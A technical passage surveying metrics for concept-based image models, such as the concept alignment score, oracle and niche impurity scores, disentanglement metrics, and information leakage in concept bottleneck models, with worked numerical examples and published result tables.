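Scores from different papers may not be on the same scale. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, the proposed model has a CAS between 0.63 and 0.86 on five datasets, and the five comparison models score between 0.01 and 0.27. Under the 2022 recipe, even noise would score about 0.49 or more, provided the vectors vary enough to form many clusters. The low scores must therefore result from fewer clusters, a different normalisation or units with only a few distinct values. The paper's scores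 can be used to rank its own models, but not for comparison with the scores below.

### The published scores

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues computed the CAS for five kinds of model on CUB, CelebA and three synthetic datasets. Each synthetic dataset has 3,000 examples, of which 600 are for testing:

- In XOR, each example is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. The two concepts record whether each number exceeds 0.5, and the task is to say whether exactly one of them does.
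- Trigonometry has the same kind of inputs and concepts as TabularToy, but its task concerns the sign of a sum of the hidden variables.
- In Dot, two hidden arrows determine each example. The concepts record whether each arrow points roughly the same way as a fixed reference arrow, and the task is to say whether the two hidden arrows point roughly the same way as each other.

The scores are means over five training runs, multiplied by 100. The "no concepts" network has the same architecture as the hybrid CBM but was trained with only the task labels.

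| Dataset | No concepts | Boolean CBM | Fuzzy CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 79.65 | 99.86 | 99.92 | 98.53 | 98.79 |
| Trigonometry | 63.02 | 85.80 | 97.84 | 73.75 | 97.55 |
| Dot | 57.31 | 93.40 | 87.86 | 72.66 | 95.98 |
| CUB | 82.12 | 81.18 | 80.79 | 83.19 | 86.14 |
| CelebA | 71.66 | 74.48 | 75.56 | 77.48 | 79.47 |

The models with concept supervision had similar concept accuracy on each dataset, so the CAS measures differences that accuracy does not. The clearest difference is on Trigonometry and Dot, where the hybrid CBM scores more than 20 points lower than the CEM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to the hybrid CBM's unlabelled units, which carry information unrelated to the concept. These units make up nearly all of the vector that k-medoids receives, so they largely determine which examples count as close.

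The CEM's advantage over the simpler CBMs is less consistent. The Fuzzy CBM scores slightly higher than the CEM on XOR and Trigonometry. On Dot, the Fuzzy CBM's 95% confidence interval (75.03 to 98.24) contains the CEM's entire interval. The CEM is clearly ahead of both the Boolean and the Fuzzy CBM only on the two photographic datasets.

Correcting for chance lowers the CelebA scores from 0.72–0.79 to 0.44–0.60 and roughly doubles the gap between the lowest and the highest. The CelebA concepts are among the most balanced attributes in the dataset, so 0.49 is a reasonable estimate of chance. The order of the models stays the same because the correction uses the same chance level for all of them.

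### Why a network without concepts scores well on CUB

On CUB, the network trained without concept labels scored 82.12 (confidence interval 81.49–82.69), above the Boolean CBM at 81.18 (80.12–82.09) and the Fuzzy CBM at 80.79 (79.36–82.75). The intervals overlap, so the result does not show that concept supervision made the vectors worse. But if the CAS measures how faithfully a representation captures its concept, it is surprising that the two models trained on 112 concepts did not score higher than the one trained on none.

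Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the structure of the labels is responsible. Many CUB concepts are active only in certain species. A network trained to recognise species places birds of the same species close together, so the resulting clusters are also homogeneous for those concepts.

The usual CUB labels make this effect very strong, because every photograph of a species has the same concept labels. If a network separated the 200 species perfectly and represented nothing else, then with 202 clusters or more, each cluster could consist of a single species, and homogeneity would be 1 for every concept. Of the 116 cluster counts, 112 are in that range, so the network could reach a CAS of at least 112/116 ≈ 0.97 without having learned to recognize a wing.

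Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues support their explanation with results on CelebA, where each concept is active in about half of the classes and the network without concept labels scores lowest, at 71.66. This evidence is weaker than it looks because all six concepts are among the attributes that define the CelebA classes, so the class determines every concept, as on CUB. A network that separated the CelebA classes perfectly would therefore also score high, even if it had not learned the concepts.

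The network without concept labels also classifies 73.41% of the CUB images correctly but only 26.80% of the CelebA images, so its CelebA vectors cannot group the classes nearly as well. CUB concepts are also rarer, which raises their chance level. The contrast between the datasets fits the explanation but does not show which of these causes produced it.

Dot offers cleaner evidence that a network can perform a task well without having a high CAS. The network without concept labels reaches 97.57% accuracy on this task, but its CAS is only 57.31, not far above chance. This can happen because the task label does not determine the concepts. Knowing whether two arrows agree with each other does not reveal which way either one points.

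For CUB, the evaluator can modify the shuffle described above by exchanging labels among whole species rather than individual images, so that all crows might receive the cardinals' wing label. Clusters that merely follow species will score about as well on these false labels as on the real ones, so the difference between the two scores reflects how closely species that share a concept lie together. Alternatively, the evaluator can use the original per-image labels.

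The same caution applies to the CEM's own score of 86.14. Its interval, 85.50–86.68, lies above that of the network without concept labels, so concept supervision seems to have contributed. But the CEM also recognised species most accurately of the five (77.11%), and tighter species groups could account for part of its lead.

### A probe for concepts left out of training

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues backed up their CAS results with a second experiment. They reasoned that an embedding space with a sensible structure should also help to predict concepts the model never saw. They trained CEMs and hybrid CBMs on CUB with a random 28 of the 112 concepts. They then trained a separate linear probe to predict each of the other 84 from the whole bottleneck of 448 numbers.

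| Model | Task accuracy | Accuracy on the 28 trained concepts | Probe accuracy on the 84 other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid CBM | 77.15% | 95.30% | 91.83% |
| CEM | 76.76% | 95.47% | 94.33% |

The two models are nearly equal on the task and on the concepts they were trained on, but the CEM's probes make about 31% fewer errors on the other concepts. This suggests that the CEM arranges its information so that a linear classifier can use it more easily. This arrangement makes the CEM bottleneck a better source of features for new tasks.

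The probe result is weaker evidence that each embedding represents its own concept. The probes read all 28 embeddings at once, and the species determines all 84 remaining labels, so a bottleneck that revealed the species more clearly would also improve the probes' predictions. A vector for "white wings" that helps predict beak shape may be useful, but someone who wants it to represent only white wings could count the same result against the model.

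### Other ways to score the clusters

Homogeneity leaves out whether the images that share a label end up together. Rosenberg and Hirschberg therefore pair it with completeness, which reverses the roles of labels and clusters:

completeness = 1 − H(K | C) / H(K)

Completeness (c) is 1 when all "yes" images are in one cluster and all "no" images are in one cluster. The V-measure is the harmonic mean of homogeneity (h) and completeness, 2hc / (h + c).

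Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for chance as well. It takes the mutual information between labels and clusters, subtracts the amount expected if the labels were shuffled, and divides by the largest value that this difference could take. In the common version, the mean of H(C) and H(K) stands in for the maximum mutual information:

AMI = (I(C; K) − expected I) / (½ (H(C) + H(K)) − expected I)

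For the eight images in the earlier example, the scores are as follows:

| Clustering | Homogeneity | Homogeneity, labels shuffled | Completeness | V-measure | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, split 3–1 and 1–3 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Four pairs, two of them mixed | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Eight single images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Homogeneity rises from 0.19 to 1 down the table, but AMI shows that none of the clusterings is much better than chance. The V-measure falls between homogeneity and AMI. It is still 0.50 when each of the eight images is its own cluster, although this problem shrinks in larger test sets. With 5,794 images, each in its own cluster, and a balanced concept, the V-measure would be about 0.15.

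Completeness and AMI have their own drawback. Both scores fall if white-winged gulls and white-winged terns form two separate clusters, even though neither cluster contains a dark-winged bird. An evaluator who accepts such subgroups should prefer homogeneity corrected for chance, while one who wants the concept to form a single group can compute AMI with exactly two clusters.

**Silhouette scores** use distances directly and need no clustering algorithm. For each group of images, let a be the mean distance between its members and b the mean distance from its members to the other group. The group's silhouette is then

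s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette s approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and it is near 0 when they overlap. The usual version computes s for each image and then averages the results. In the earlier example of six photographs with scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.97, the low group has a = 0.04, the high group has a = 0.047, and both have b = 0.853. The average silhouette is 0.95.

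De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *V-CEM*, use this score, which they call Concept Representation Cohesiveness. They also propose V-CEM, a variant of the CEM whose training pulls each embedding towards one of two learned centres, one for "present" and one for "absent". Some of their results are below. Higher scores mean tighter groups.

| Model | Adding two digits | CelebA | Restaurant reviews | Film reviews |
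|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| CEM | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| V-CEM | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

On each dataset, these three models' concept accuracies differ by at most 1.2 percentage points. But the CBM now scores far above the CEM on CelebA, whereas the CEM had a higher CAS than both simpler CBMs. The two papers use different CelebA tasks and train their networks differently, which may explain some of the reversal, but the differences between the metrics would also produce it.

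Suppose that four images without a concept all lie at 0 on a line, and four images with it lie in two pairs, at 6 and 10, because they show two species. Every sensible clustering is perfectly homogeneous, so the CAS is 1. The silhouette is 1 for the first group but only 0.67 for the second, whose members are spread out, so the average is 0.83. Images that share a concept value can spread out in 16 dimensions in a CEM, but in only one in a CBM that outputs probabilities, where the squashing function also pushes most values towards 0 or 1.

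Which score is more relevant depends on the use. De Santis and colleagues care about interventions, in which a person corrects a concept. In a V-CEM, the person replaces the concept's embedding with the centre for its true value, which should work better if the label predictor was trained on embeddings near that centre. When they added noise to the inputs and corrected mispredicted concepts, the CEM, which had low silhouettes, barely responded. However, a higher silhouette does not always mean a better response. On the film reviews, another vector-based model with a silhouette of 0.50 responded better than V-CEM did with 0.67.

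De Santis and colleagues form the two groups from the model's own concept predictions, not the true labels. This makes the score usable on unlabelled data, but a model that is confidently wrong can score very well. If a unit named "white wings" actually detected black beaks, its silhouette would be unaffected. On CelebA, about 17% of the concept predictions are wrong. An evaluator who has labels should form the groups from them, or at least report concept accuracy with the silhouette.

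A related measure is how much a concept's embedding varies between images. *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations* (2025) treats a high variance around the mean embedding as a sign that a CEM represents the concept inconsistently. However, raw variance depends on scale, so doubling every vector quadruples it without changing how the vectors cluster. If the calculation pools images with and without the concept, moving the two groups further apart also raises the variance. It is better to compare the variance within each group with the distance between the groups, which is similar to the silhouette.

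### Cosine similarity and the other "concept alignments"

*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept alignment" to mean the average cosine similarity between the concept outputs of images in the same class, rather than the CAS. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Here each vector contains an image's values for all concepts, and the groups are task classes, such as bird species. The score therefore measures how uniform the concept outputs are within each class and does not evaluate any single concept.

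Vemuri and colleagues tested a standard CBM and their own variant, which combines concepts through logical operations such as "and" and "or":

| Model | CUB | AwA2 (animals) | CIFAR100 (everyday objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.862 | 0.975 | 0.994 |
| LogicCBM | 0.928 | 0.981 | 1.000 |

These scores don't measure the distance between classes, so a model that gave every image the same vector would score a perfect 1. On CIFAR100, the standard CBM scores 0.994 but classifies only 55.39% of the images correctly. Its vectors are almost parallel within each class, but evidently many of them are also close to those of other classes.

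This is partly because probabilities are never negative, which keeps all the vectors in one corner of the space. If two classes each have five active concepts out of ten and share four of them, their ideal yes/no vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8. A within-class similarity of 0.86 therefore means little without the between-class similarity for comparison.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes a between-class measure, Separation, which is the mean cosine distance between the classes' average concept vectors. The vectors come from running a text encoder on the concept phrases, so the published scores describe lists of concepts, not what a network computes from images. The same formula would work for images, and a representation that gives every image the same vector would score 0. The paper's other measure, Purity, compares each class average with the vector for the class name.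 Despite its name, it does not measure whether a representation carries information about other concepts.

*Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses "concept alignment" in a third sense, to mean concept accuracy. Readers therefore need to check which of the three meanings a paper uses before comparing its concept alignment score with another paper's.

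### Why a t-SNE plot is not a measurement

Papers on concept embeddings often include a t-SNE plot, which shows high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions and is designed to keep near neighbours together. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the "white wings" embedding of a CEM this way and coloured each bird by its true label. Birds with white wings fall in one region and the rest in another, with smaller clumps inside each. In the same plot for a hybrid CBM, the colours are mixed.

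Such a plot can suggest what to measure. After seeing the clumps, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues looked at the nearest neighbours of a few birds in the original embedding space and found that these neighbours tended to be birds of the same type. They concluded that the CEM sorts images first by concept and then by species, which helps when interpreting its CAS and silhouette.

The t-SNE plot gives no number to compare with chance or with another model. t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods but can distort larger distances, so the width of the gap between two groups on the page is a poor guide to the gap in the original space. The picture also changes with the random starting positions and with perplexity, a setting that controls roughly how many neighbours count for each point. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a perplexity of 30 and 1,500 iterations, and other choices could split or merge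 the clumps.

Another problem with the comparison between the two models is that the main plots for the hybrid CBM use only the shared unlabelled units, so every concept has practically the same arrangement of points, coloured differently. One arrangement is unlikely to separate "white wings", "brown upperparts" and "solid breast pattern" equally well. A second set of plots adds the concept's own probability to the vector. The colours are still mixed, but a single number has little influence on distances between vectors with so many other entries.

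A simple replacement, which needs no clustering or projection, is to find each image's five nearest neighbours in the original space and report how often they share its concept label. By chance, two images would share a label 50% of the time for a balanced concept and 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) for a concept present in 10% of images. On CUB, the evaluator should leave out neighbours of the same species, because they share the label automatically.

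## Measuring whether a concept's representation carries information about other concepts

Vectors for "white wings" can cluster by wing colour and still contain information about beak colour. An evaluator can test for this by trying to predict beak colour from the vectors. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, ran this kind of test on concept bottleneck models (CBMs) trained on the data that TabularToy later extended. The three concepts in that data are independent, so a unit that carries only its own concept should predict the other two no better than chance (an AUC-ROC of 0.5). The units they tested scored above 0.6.

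Real concepts are correlated, so the evaluator needs to compare a unit's AUC for predicting another concept with the AUC of the unit's own true label, not with 0.5. Suppose again that half of all birds have white bellies, and that 90% of those birds and 10% of the rest have white wings. The true label for white wings then predicts a white belly with an AUC of 0.90. A unit that reproduced the wing label exactly would also reach 0.90 and still be pure.

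### The purity matrix and the oracle impurity score

To get this comparison, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2023) make each prediction twice, once from the learned representations and once from the true labels.

1. Split the labelled test examples into two parts, 80% and 20%.
2. For each pair of concepts i and j, use the larger part to train a small network that predicts the true label of concept j from the learned representation of concept i. The network has one hidden layer of 32 units.
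3. Compute its AUC on the smaller part and write the result in row i, column j. The completed table is the purity matrix, π(ĉ, c).
4. Build a second matrix, π(c, c), using the true label of concept i in place of its learned representation.
5. Compute the oracle impurity score (OIS) for the k concepts:

   OIS = 2 · ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖ / k

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Since each AUC lies between 0.5 and 1, no entry of the difference can exceed 0.5, and the norm is at most k/2. The factor 2/k therefore keeps the score between 0 and 1.

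Take two independent concepts, "white wings" and "black beak":

| | Predicting wings | Predicting beak |
|---|---|---|
| From the learned wings unit | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| From the learned beak unit | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| From the true wings label | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| From the true beak label | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The differences are −0.02, 0.30, 0.10 and −0.03. Their squares add up to 0.1013, whose square root is 0.318. With k = 2, the factor 2/k is 1, so the OIS is about 0.32. Nearly all of it comes from the wings unit, which predicts the beak far better than it should.

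Step 4 needs no networks for yes/no concepts, because the AUC of a two-valued label is ½ · (1 + |a − b|). Here, a is the share of birds with concept j that also have concept i, and b is the share of birds without concept j that have concept i. In the belly example, the AUC is ½ · (1 + 0.8) = 0.90. Step 2 takes the most computation, since the 112 concepts of the CUB bird dataset require 12,544 small networks.

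The idea of a true-label baseline is older than the OIS. *SimVAE* (2019) compares the mutual information between a model's dimensions and the true factors with the mutual information among the true factors.

The OIS also works for unnamed dimensions, as long as some examples have concept labels. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compute the AUC for every combination of dimension and concept, pair the dimension and concept with the highest AUC, remove both, and repeat until every concept has a dimension.

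If each representation predicts its own concept perfectly and predicts every other concept with an AUC 0.10 higher than the labels do, the OIS is close to 0.20 for a large set of concepts. As a rule of thumb, the OIS is about twice the typical excess in AUC.

The rule fails when representations lack information, because squaring removes the sign of each difference. If all units output noise and there are two independent concepts, the diagonal entries fall from 1 to 0.5 and the OIS is 0.71, although no information has passed between the concepts. With k independent concepts, the OIS is 1/√k, which is only 0.09 for 112 concepts. A useless bottleneck can therefore have a low OIS on a large concept set. Evaluators should report the diagonal of the purity matrix next to the score and examine positive and negative differences separately.

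### The niche impurity score

The OIS examines one representation at a time, so it can miss information about the beak that a model spreads over several units, none of which is very informative alone. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose the niche impurity score (NIS) to detect such information.

1. Train one classifier to predict all true concepts from all learned representations together. Theirs has two hidden layers of 20 units.
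2. For each true concept, rank the learned representations by the absolute value of their correlation with its label. For a vector, use the entry with the highest correlation.
3. Choose a threshold β between 0 and 1. The representations whose correlation exceeds β form the concept's niche.
4. Hide the niche from the classifier and record the AUC with which it predicts the concept from everything outside.
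5. Average this AUC over all concepts, repeat for β = 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1, and compute the area under the resulting curve.

If nothing outside the niche helps to predict the concept, the AUC is 0.5 at every β from 0 to 1. The area under this flat line is also 0.5, so a score of 0.5 means no impurity. A score of 1 would mean that the remaining representations always predict the concept perfectly.

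Suppose a bottleneck has one unit for each of two independent concepts, wings and beak. The wings unit has a correlation of 0.95 with the wings label. The beak unit has a correlation of 0.30 with the wings label but predicts it with an AUC of 0.80.

| Threshold β | Niche for "white wings" | Left outside | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.30 | both units | nothing | 0.50 |
| 0.30 to 0.95 | wings unit | beak unit | 0.80 |
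| 0.95 to 1 | empty | both units | 1.00 |

The area is 0.30 · 0.50 + 0.65 · 0.80 + 0.05 · 1.00 = 0.72. With a pure beak unit, it would be about 0.53, slightly above 0.5 because the wings unit itself drops out of its niche at the highest thresholds.

The example also shows a weakness of the NIS, which can improve when a representation becomes more impure. If the beak unit becomes more impure, its correlation with the wings label might rise to 0.60 and its AUC to 0.85. The unit then stays inside the niche until β reaches 0.60, and the area falls to 0.60 · 0.50 + 0.35 · 0.85 + 0.05 · 1.00 = 0.65. The score improves because the impurity is easier to find by correlation. This may partly explain why Parisini and colleagues later found that the NIS tended to fall as leakage rose.

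Unlike the OIS, the NIS does not adjust for correlations between concepts in the data. A value of 0.65 can be harmless on one dataset but indicate a problem on another, so the score can at best rank models on the same data.

### The metrics they were meant to replace

Researchers in a neighbouring field, disentanglement learning, had been measuring something similar for years. They train models to give each independent factor behind the data, such as the position or size of a shape, its own dimension. Three of the field's metrics are widely used.

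*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) introduced the **mutual information gap** (MIG). For each factor, the evaluator finds the two dimensions that have the highest mutual information with it, subtracts the lower value from the higher, and divides by the factor's entropy. The MIG is the average over all factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) estimates the mutual information by sorting the values of each dimension into 20 bins, using 10,000 examples.

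Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) introduced **separated attribute predictability** (SAP) in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*. SAP also takes the gap between the best and second-best dimension for each factor, but it scores a dimension by how well a simple predictor, such as a linear one, recovers the factor from that dimension alone.

**DCI** stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. As *DCI-ES* (2022) explains, the evaluator trains a probe to predict all factors from all dimensions and records how important each dimension is for each factor. Informativeness depends on the probe's prediction error. Disentanglement is high if each dimension matters for only one factor, and completeness is high if each factor needs only one dimension. To score one dimension's disentanglement, the evaluator scales its importances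 to sum to 1, computes their entropy using the number of factors as the logarithm base, and subtracts the entropy from 1. With two factors and importances of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 and the score is 0.53.

MIG and SAP measure whether one dimension is much more informative about a factor than the others are, but not whether that same dimension is also the most informative about other factors. Suppose one dimension takes four values, one for each combination of wing and beak colour, and a second dimension is noise. The first has one bit of information about each concept and the second has none, so the MIG is a perfect 1. DCI disentanglement gives the first dimension a score of 0 because it is equally important for both concepts. *FAVAE* (2019) encountered this problem in practice and excluded such cases from its MIG results.

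All three metrics treat each concept as a single number, so they do not apply directly to the vectors of a concept embedding model (CEM). They also penalize any dependence between concepts. In the earlier example of correlated wings and bellies, even a model that output the true labels would get a MIG of only 0.47, because the belly label carries 0.53 bits of information about the wings. Some other disentanglement metrics require the evaluator to generate new examples from chosen concept values, which is rarely possible with photographs.

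### A test with a known answer

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the metrics on representations they had built by hand. They drew 3,000 examples of five normally distributed variables with pairwise correlations of 0.25, and defined each concept by whether one of the variables was positive. They then encoded the concepts in two ways.

In the pure encoding, a concept that is present gets a random value between 0.95 and 1, and a concept that is absent gets one between 0 and 0.05. The impure encoding uses the same two ranges but divides each into 16 equal slices, one for every combination of the other four concepts. A value of 0.967, for example, means that the concept is present and that the other four take one particular combination. Each number therefore encodes all five concepts. Any threshold between 0.05 and 0.95 still gives perfect concept accuracy for both encodings.

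| Metric | Better if | Pure encoding | Impure encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OIS | lower | 4.69% | 22.58% |
| NIS | lower | 66.25% | 72.36% |
| MIG | higher | 99.93% | 99.93% |
| SAP | higher | 48.74% | 48.83% |
| DCI disentanglement | higher | 99.99% | 99.50% |

The scores are means over five random datasets. The OIS and NIS both separate the encodings with statistical confidence. MIG and SAP do not, and DCI falls by less than half a percentage point, a difference that is statistically clear but that no evaluator would notice in practice. (The printed MIG is slightly too high for the data described. At this correlation, one concept's label carries about 0.02 bits about another, so a perfect encoding should score about 98%. The comparison between the two columns does not depend on this.)

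MIG fails here because its bins are too wide. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used 20 bins, each about 0.05 wide, which is the width of the range that contained all 16 slices. If the bins were as narrow as the slices, every unit would have one bit of information about every concept, so the gap between the best and second-best units would vanish and the MIG would drop to 0. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of estimating mutual information than against the MIG formula. An evaluator who uses bins should try several widths.

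The OIS also misses much of the hidden information. The true labels in this test predict one another with an AUC of 0.58, whereas a perfect predictor using the impure encoding would reach 1 for every pair. That would give an OIS of about 75%, so the measured 22.58% is less than a third of what perfect prediction would give. A network with 32 hidden units, trained for 25 passes over the data, apparently cannot learn to distinguish all the slices. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that both scores level off once the helper networks are large enough, but they checked this on CBMs trained on dSprites, where the impurities may be easier to detect.

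At the low end of the scale, the pure encoding scores above 0. Each AUC contains some random error, and because the errors are squared, they can only add to the OIS. Parisini and colleagues later found the same problem in hard CBMs, along with large variation between repeated computations. An OIS of 5% should not count as evidence of impurity unless a pure baseline on the same data scores clearly lower.

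The pure encoding's NIS of 66.25% instead comes from dependence among the true labels. Four of them together predict the fifth with an AUC of about 0.65, which alone would put the NIS near 63%. The impure encoding scores only six points higher, probably because the classifier was trained with every unit available. It could read each concept from its own unit, so it did not need to learn the much harder task of recovering the concept from slices of the other units.

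### Impurity in trained models

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues applied the scores to trained networks and found that CBMs that pass on logits were generally less pure than CBMs that pass on probabilities. They attribute this to logits being unbounded, which leaves more room for extra information. However, the NIS did not detect the difference on 3dshapes.

To see whether impurity affects the use of a model, they trained a probability CBM and a logit CBM on dSprites with independent concepts. The two had fairly similar concept and task accuracy, but the logit model had considerably higher OIS and NIS scores. They then corrected randomly chosen concepts. In the probability model, they replaced each value with the true 0 or 1. In the logit model, they used the 5th percentile of the unit's values if the concept was absent and the 95th if it was present. Task accuracy rose in the probability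 model but dropped significantly in the logit model.

An impure unit could produce this drop, since a correction also erases any other information the unit carried. But the two models also differed in how the corrections worked, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then compared two logit models with the same concept encoder design but different label predictors. One predictor had hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, and the other had hidden layers of 8 and 4. Corrections helped the larger model and harmed the smaller one, which again had the higher impurity scores.

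Two pairs of models are a small sample, and a label predictor with 8 and 4 hidden units may perform poorly on unusual inputs for reasons unrelated to purity. The experiments support treating a high score as a warning before relying on interventions, but they do not establish a score below which interventions are safe.

Small concept encoders also produced impure representations. On TabularToy, the OIS rose and concept accuracy fell as the encoder shrank, while the size of the label predictor had less effect. Part of this rise may come from missing information, which raises the OIS in the same way as extra information.

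Incomplete concept sets have a similar effect. Mahinpei and colleagues left one of their three concepts out of training, and the two remaining units then predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. The model solved the task almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999, although a network given the true labels of the same two concepts reached only 0.875. An extra unlabelled unit did not reliably absorb the missing concept. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, found the same tendency on CUB. When they removed the half of the concepts most useful for the task, the OIS of a CEM variant trained for interventions rose from 8.7% to 20.9%. (Their scores for a jointly trained soft CBM with all concepts, 4.69 ± 0.43 and 66.25 ± 2.31, match those of the hand-built pure encoding from 2023 digit for digit, so readers should not rely on that row.)

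### Why concept whitening was impure

Concept whitening is a layer that rotates a network's internal space so that each labelled concept lies along its own axis, and that removes the correlations between axes. Although it uses concept labels, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found its representations at least as impure by the OIS as those of methods without concept labels. CBMs, which also use concept labels, were the purest models they tested.

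Mahinpei and colleagues trained a concept whitening model to decide whether a handwritten digit was less than 4. They aligned one axis with the concept "is 1" and another with "is 2", and left "is 3" without an axis. The axes were uncorrelated and met the purity criteria that the method's inventors had proposed, but the researchers could still predict any of the three concepts from any axis.

One reason is that those criteria use a single summary value per concept, while the label predictor receives a grid of values, which can carry much more information. Measured by the OIS, representations that kept the full grid were less pure than those reduced to one number. The other reason is that uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its correlation with x² is zero, yet x determines x² completely. The ranking step of the NIS also misses such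 dependence, because it finds only linear relationships.

The comparison with disentanglement models shows that a low NIS can mislead. Weakly supervised models, which learn from pairs of images known to share a factor, had a lower NIS than unsupervised ones. But when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues checked how well each model's full representation predicted the concepts, the weakly supervised models did worse, so their lower scores were at least partly due to missing information rather than purity.

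### What alignment demands beyond purity

Purity compares a representation with labels. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) ask when a person is justified in naming a model's dimension after one of their own concepts. They imagine that the person has a knob for each concept and turns one knob at a time while watching the model's dimensions. If the person can work out which dimension corresponds to which knob and how it will respond, they can give that dimension the concept's name.

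For concepts that can vary independently, Marconato and colleagues call a representation aligned if it meets two conditions:

- **No mixing.** Each dimension depends on only one concept. As long as that concept stays fixed, the dimension does not change, even when someone forcibly changes all the others.
- **Monotonicity.** As the concept increases, the dimension's average value always rises or always falls.

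The first condition is stricter than purity because it concerns forced changes, not predictions on existing data. Suppose that a unit named "white wings" actually responds to white bellies, in the dataset where the two agree on 90% of birds. The unit predicts wings with an AUC of 0.90 and bellies with an AUC of 1, while a correct unit would do the reverse. If the belly unit is perfect, the OIS is only 0.14, even though the wings unit represents the wrong concept. Changing the belly color while keeping the wings the same would expose the error. With photographs, this requires edited images, as in the locality tests described earlier.

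The second condition tests whether the values follow the concept's order, which no purity score measures. Suppose a dimension encodes five sizes, from smallest to largest, as 0.1, 0.7, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5. It identifies the size perfectly and carries no other information, but a person who sees the value rise cannot tell whether the object has grown. For a yes/no concept, the condition requires only that the average differ between "present" and "absent", so it adds little on datasets such as CUB.

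Marconato and colleagues also prove that aligned concepts cannot leak, meaning they do not help predict a label that depends only on other, independent factors. However, alignment is relative to a person. "Intraepithelial" may be clear to a doctor but meaningless to the patient. A purity score computed from dataset labels measures agreement with whoever supplied those labels, and a user may mean something else by the same word.

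Related concepts need a looser definition. A model might store an object's position as an angle and a distance, while a person thinks of horizontal and vertical coordinates. Each of the model's numbers then mixes two of the person's concepts, but the pair still describes only position. Marconato and colleagues allow such mixing within a block of related concepts if the person can follow the conversion, but forbid it between blocks. One concept can also affect another. Heating metal changes its colour, so an aligned representation of colour should change when someone changes the metal's temperature.

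Marconato and colleagues recommend measuring alignment by testing its two conditions separately. For the first, the evaluator changes the other concepts and records how much the dimension moves. In the hand-built impure encoding, such a change shifts a value by less than 0.05, which looks negligible as a difference between averages, but a measure that compares whole distributions would find no overlap between the slices. For the second condition, the evaluator changes one concept by various amounts and computes the rank correlation between the size of each change and the size of the response. A version of DCI with a linear probe tests both conditions at once, but it can give a low score to a dimension that rises steadily along a curve.

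These procedures assume that the evaluator can change one concept without changing the others. Marconato and colleagues know of no metric suited to concepts that influence one another.

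## Measuring hidden task information in concept representations

Purity scores test a concept's representation for information about other concepts. During training, however, a model benefits most from extra information about the task. Parisini and colleagues illustrate the danger with a medical model whose biopsy concepts also encode metastasis. Suppose a concept bottleneck model (CBM) scores biopsy images for features that pathologists look for, such as irregular cell nuclei, and uses the scores to predict whether the cancer has spread. Two tumours may have equally irregular nuclei, but if the one that has spread gets a slightly higher score, the label predictor can use the difference. The doctor then sees a diagnosis that seems to rest on the nuclei but actually depends on this hidden signal. Correcting the score may make the diagnosis worse, because it removes the signal.

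This use of information beyond a concept's true label is leakage.

### How leakage arises

In joint training, a small distortion of a concept can lower the task loss by much more than it raises the concept loss. Suppose two patients have irregular nuclei, only one has metastasis, and no labelled concept tells them apart. If the encoder outputs 0.99 for both, the label predictor can do no better than predict a 50% chance of metastasis for each, which gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.69 per patient. If the encoder lowers its output for the patient without metastasis to 0.96, the concept loss rises by only 0.03 (from −ln 0.99 to −ln 0.96). A label predictor flexible enough to tell 0.96 from 0.99 can then bring the task loss for both patients close to zero, a total reduction of almost 1.39. The distortion therefore lowers the joint loss for any λ (the weight on the concept error) below about 45,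 and concept accuracy stays at 100%.

Researchers first attributed hidden task information to joint training. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reported that a jointly trained CBM learns information about the target before the concept layer, and suggested that independent training may be the only scheme that meets all three of the paper's criteria for a CBM.

In the same year, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that leakage also occurs when the concept encoder is trained without the task labels. They trained an encoder to recognise two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data that contained no fours or fives. They then froze it and trained a label predictor to decide from the encoder's two output probabilities whether a digit was odd or even. The true concept labels are "no" for every image, so a predictor given only those labels would have to guess,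 with 50% accuracy. The predictor trained on the encoder's probabilities reached 69% accuracy.

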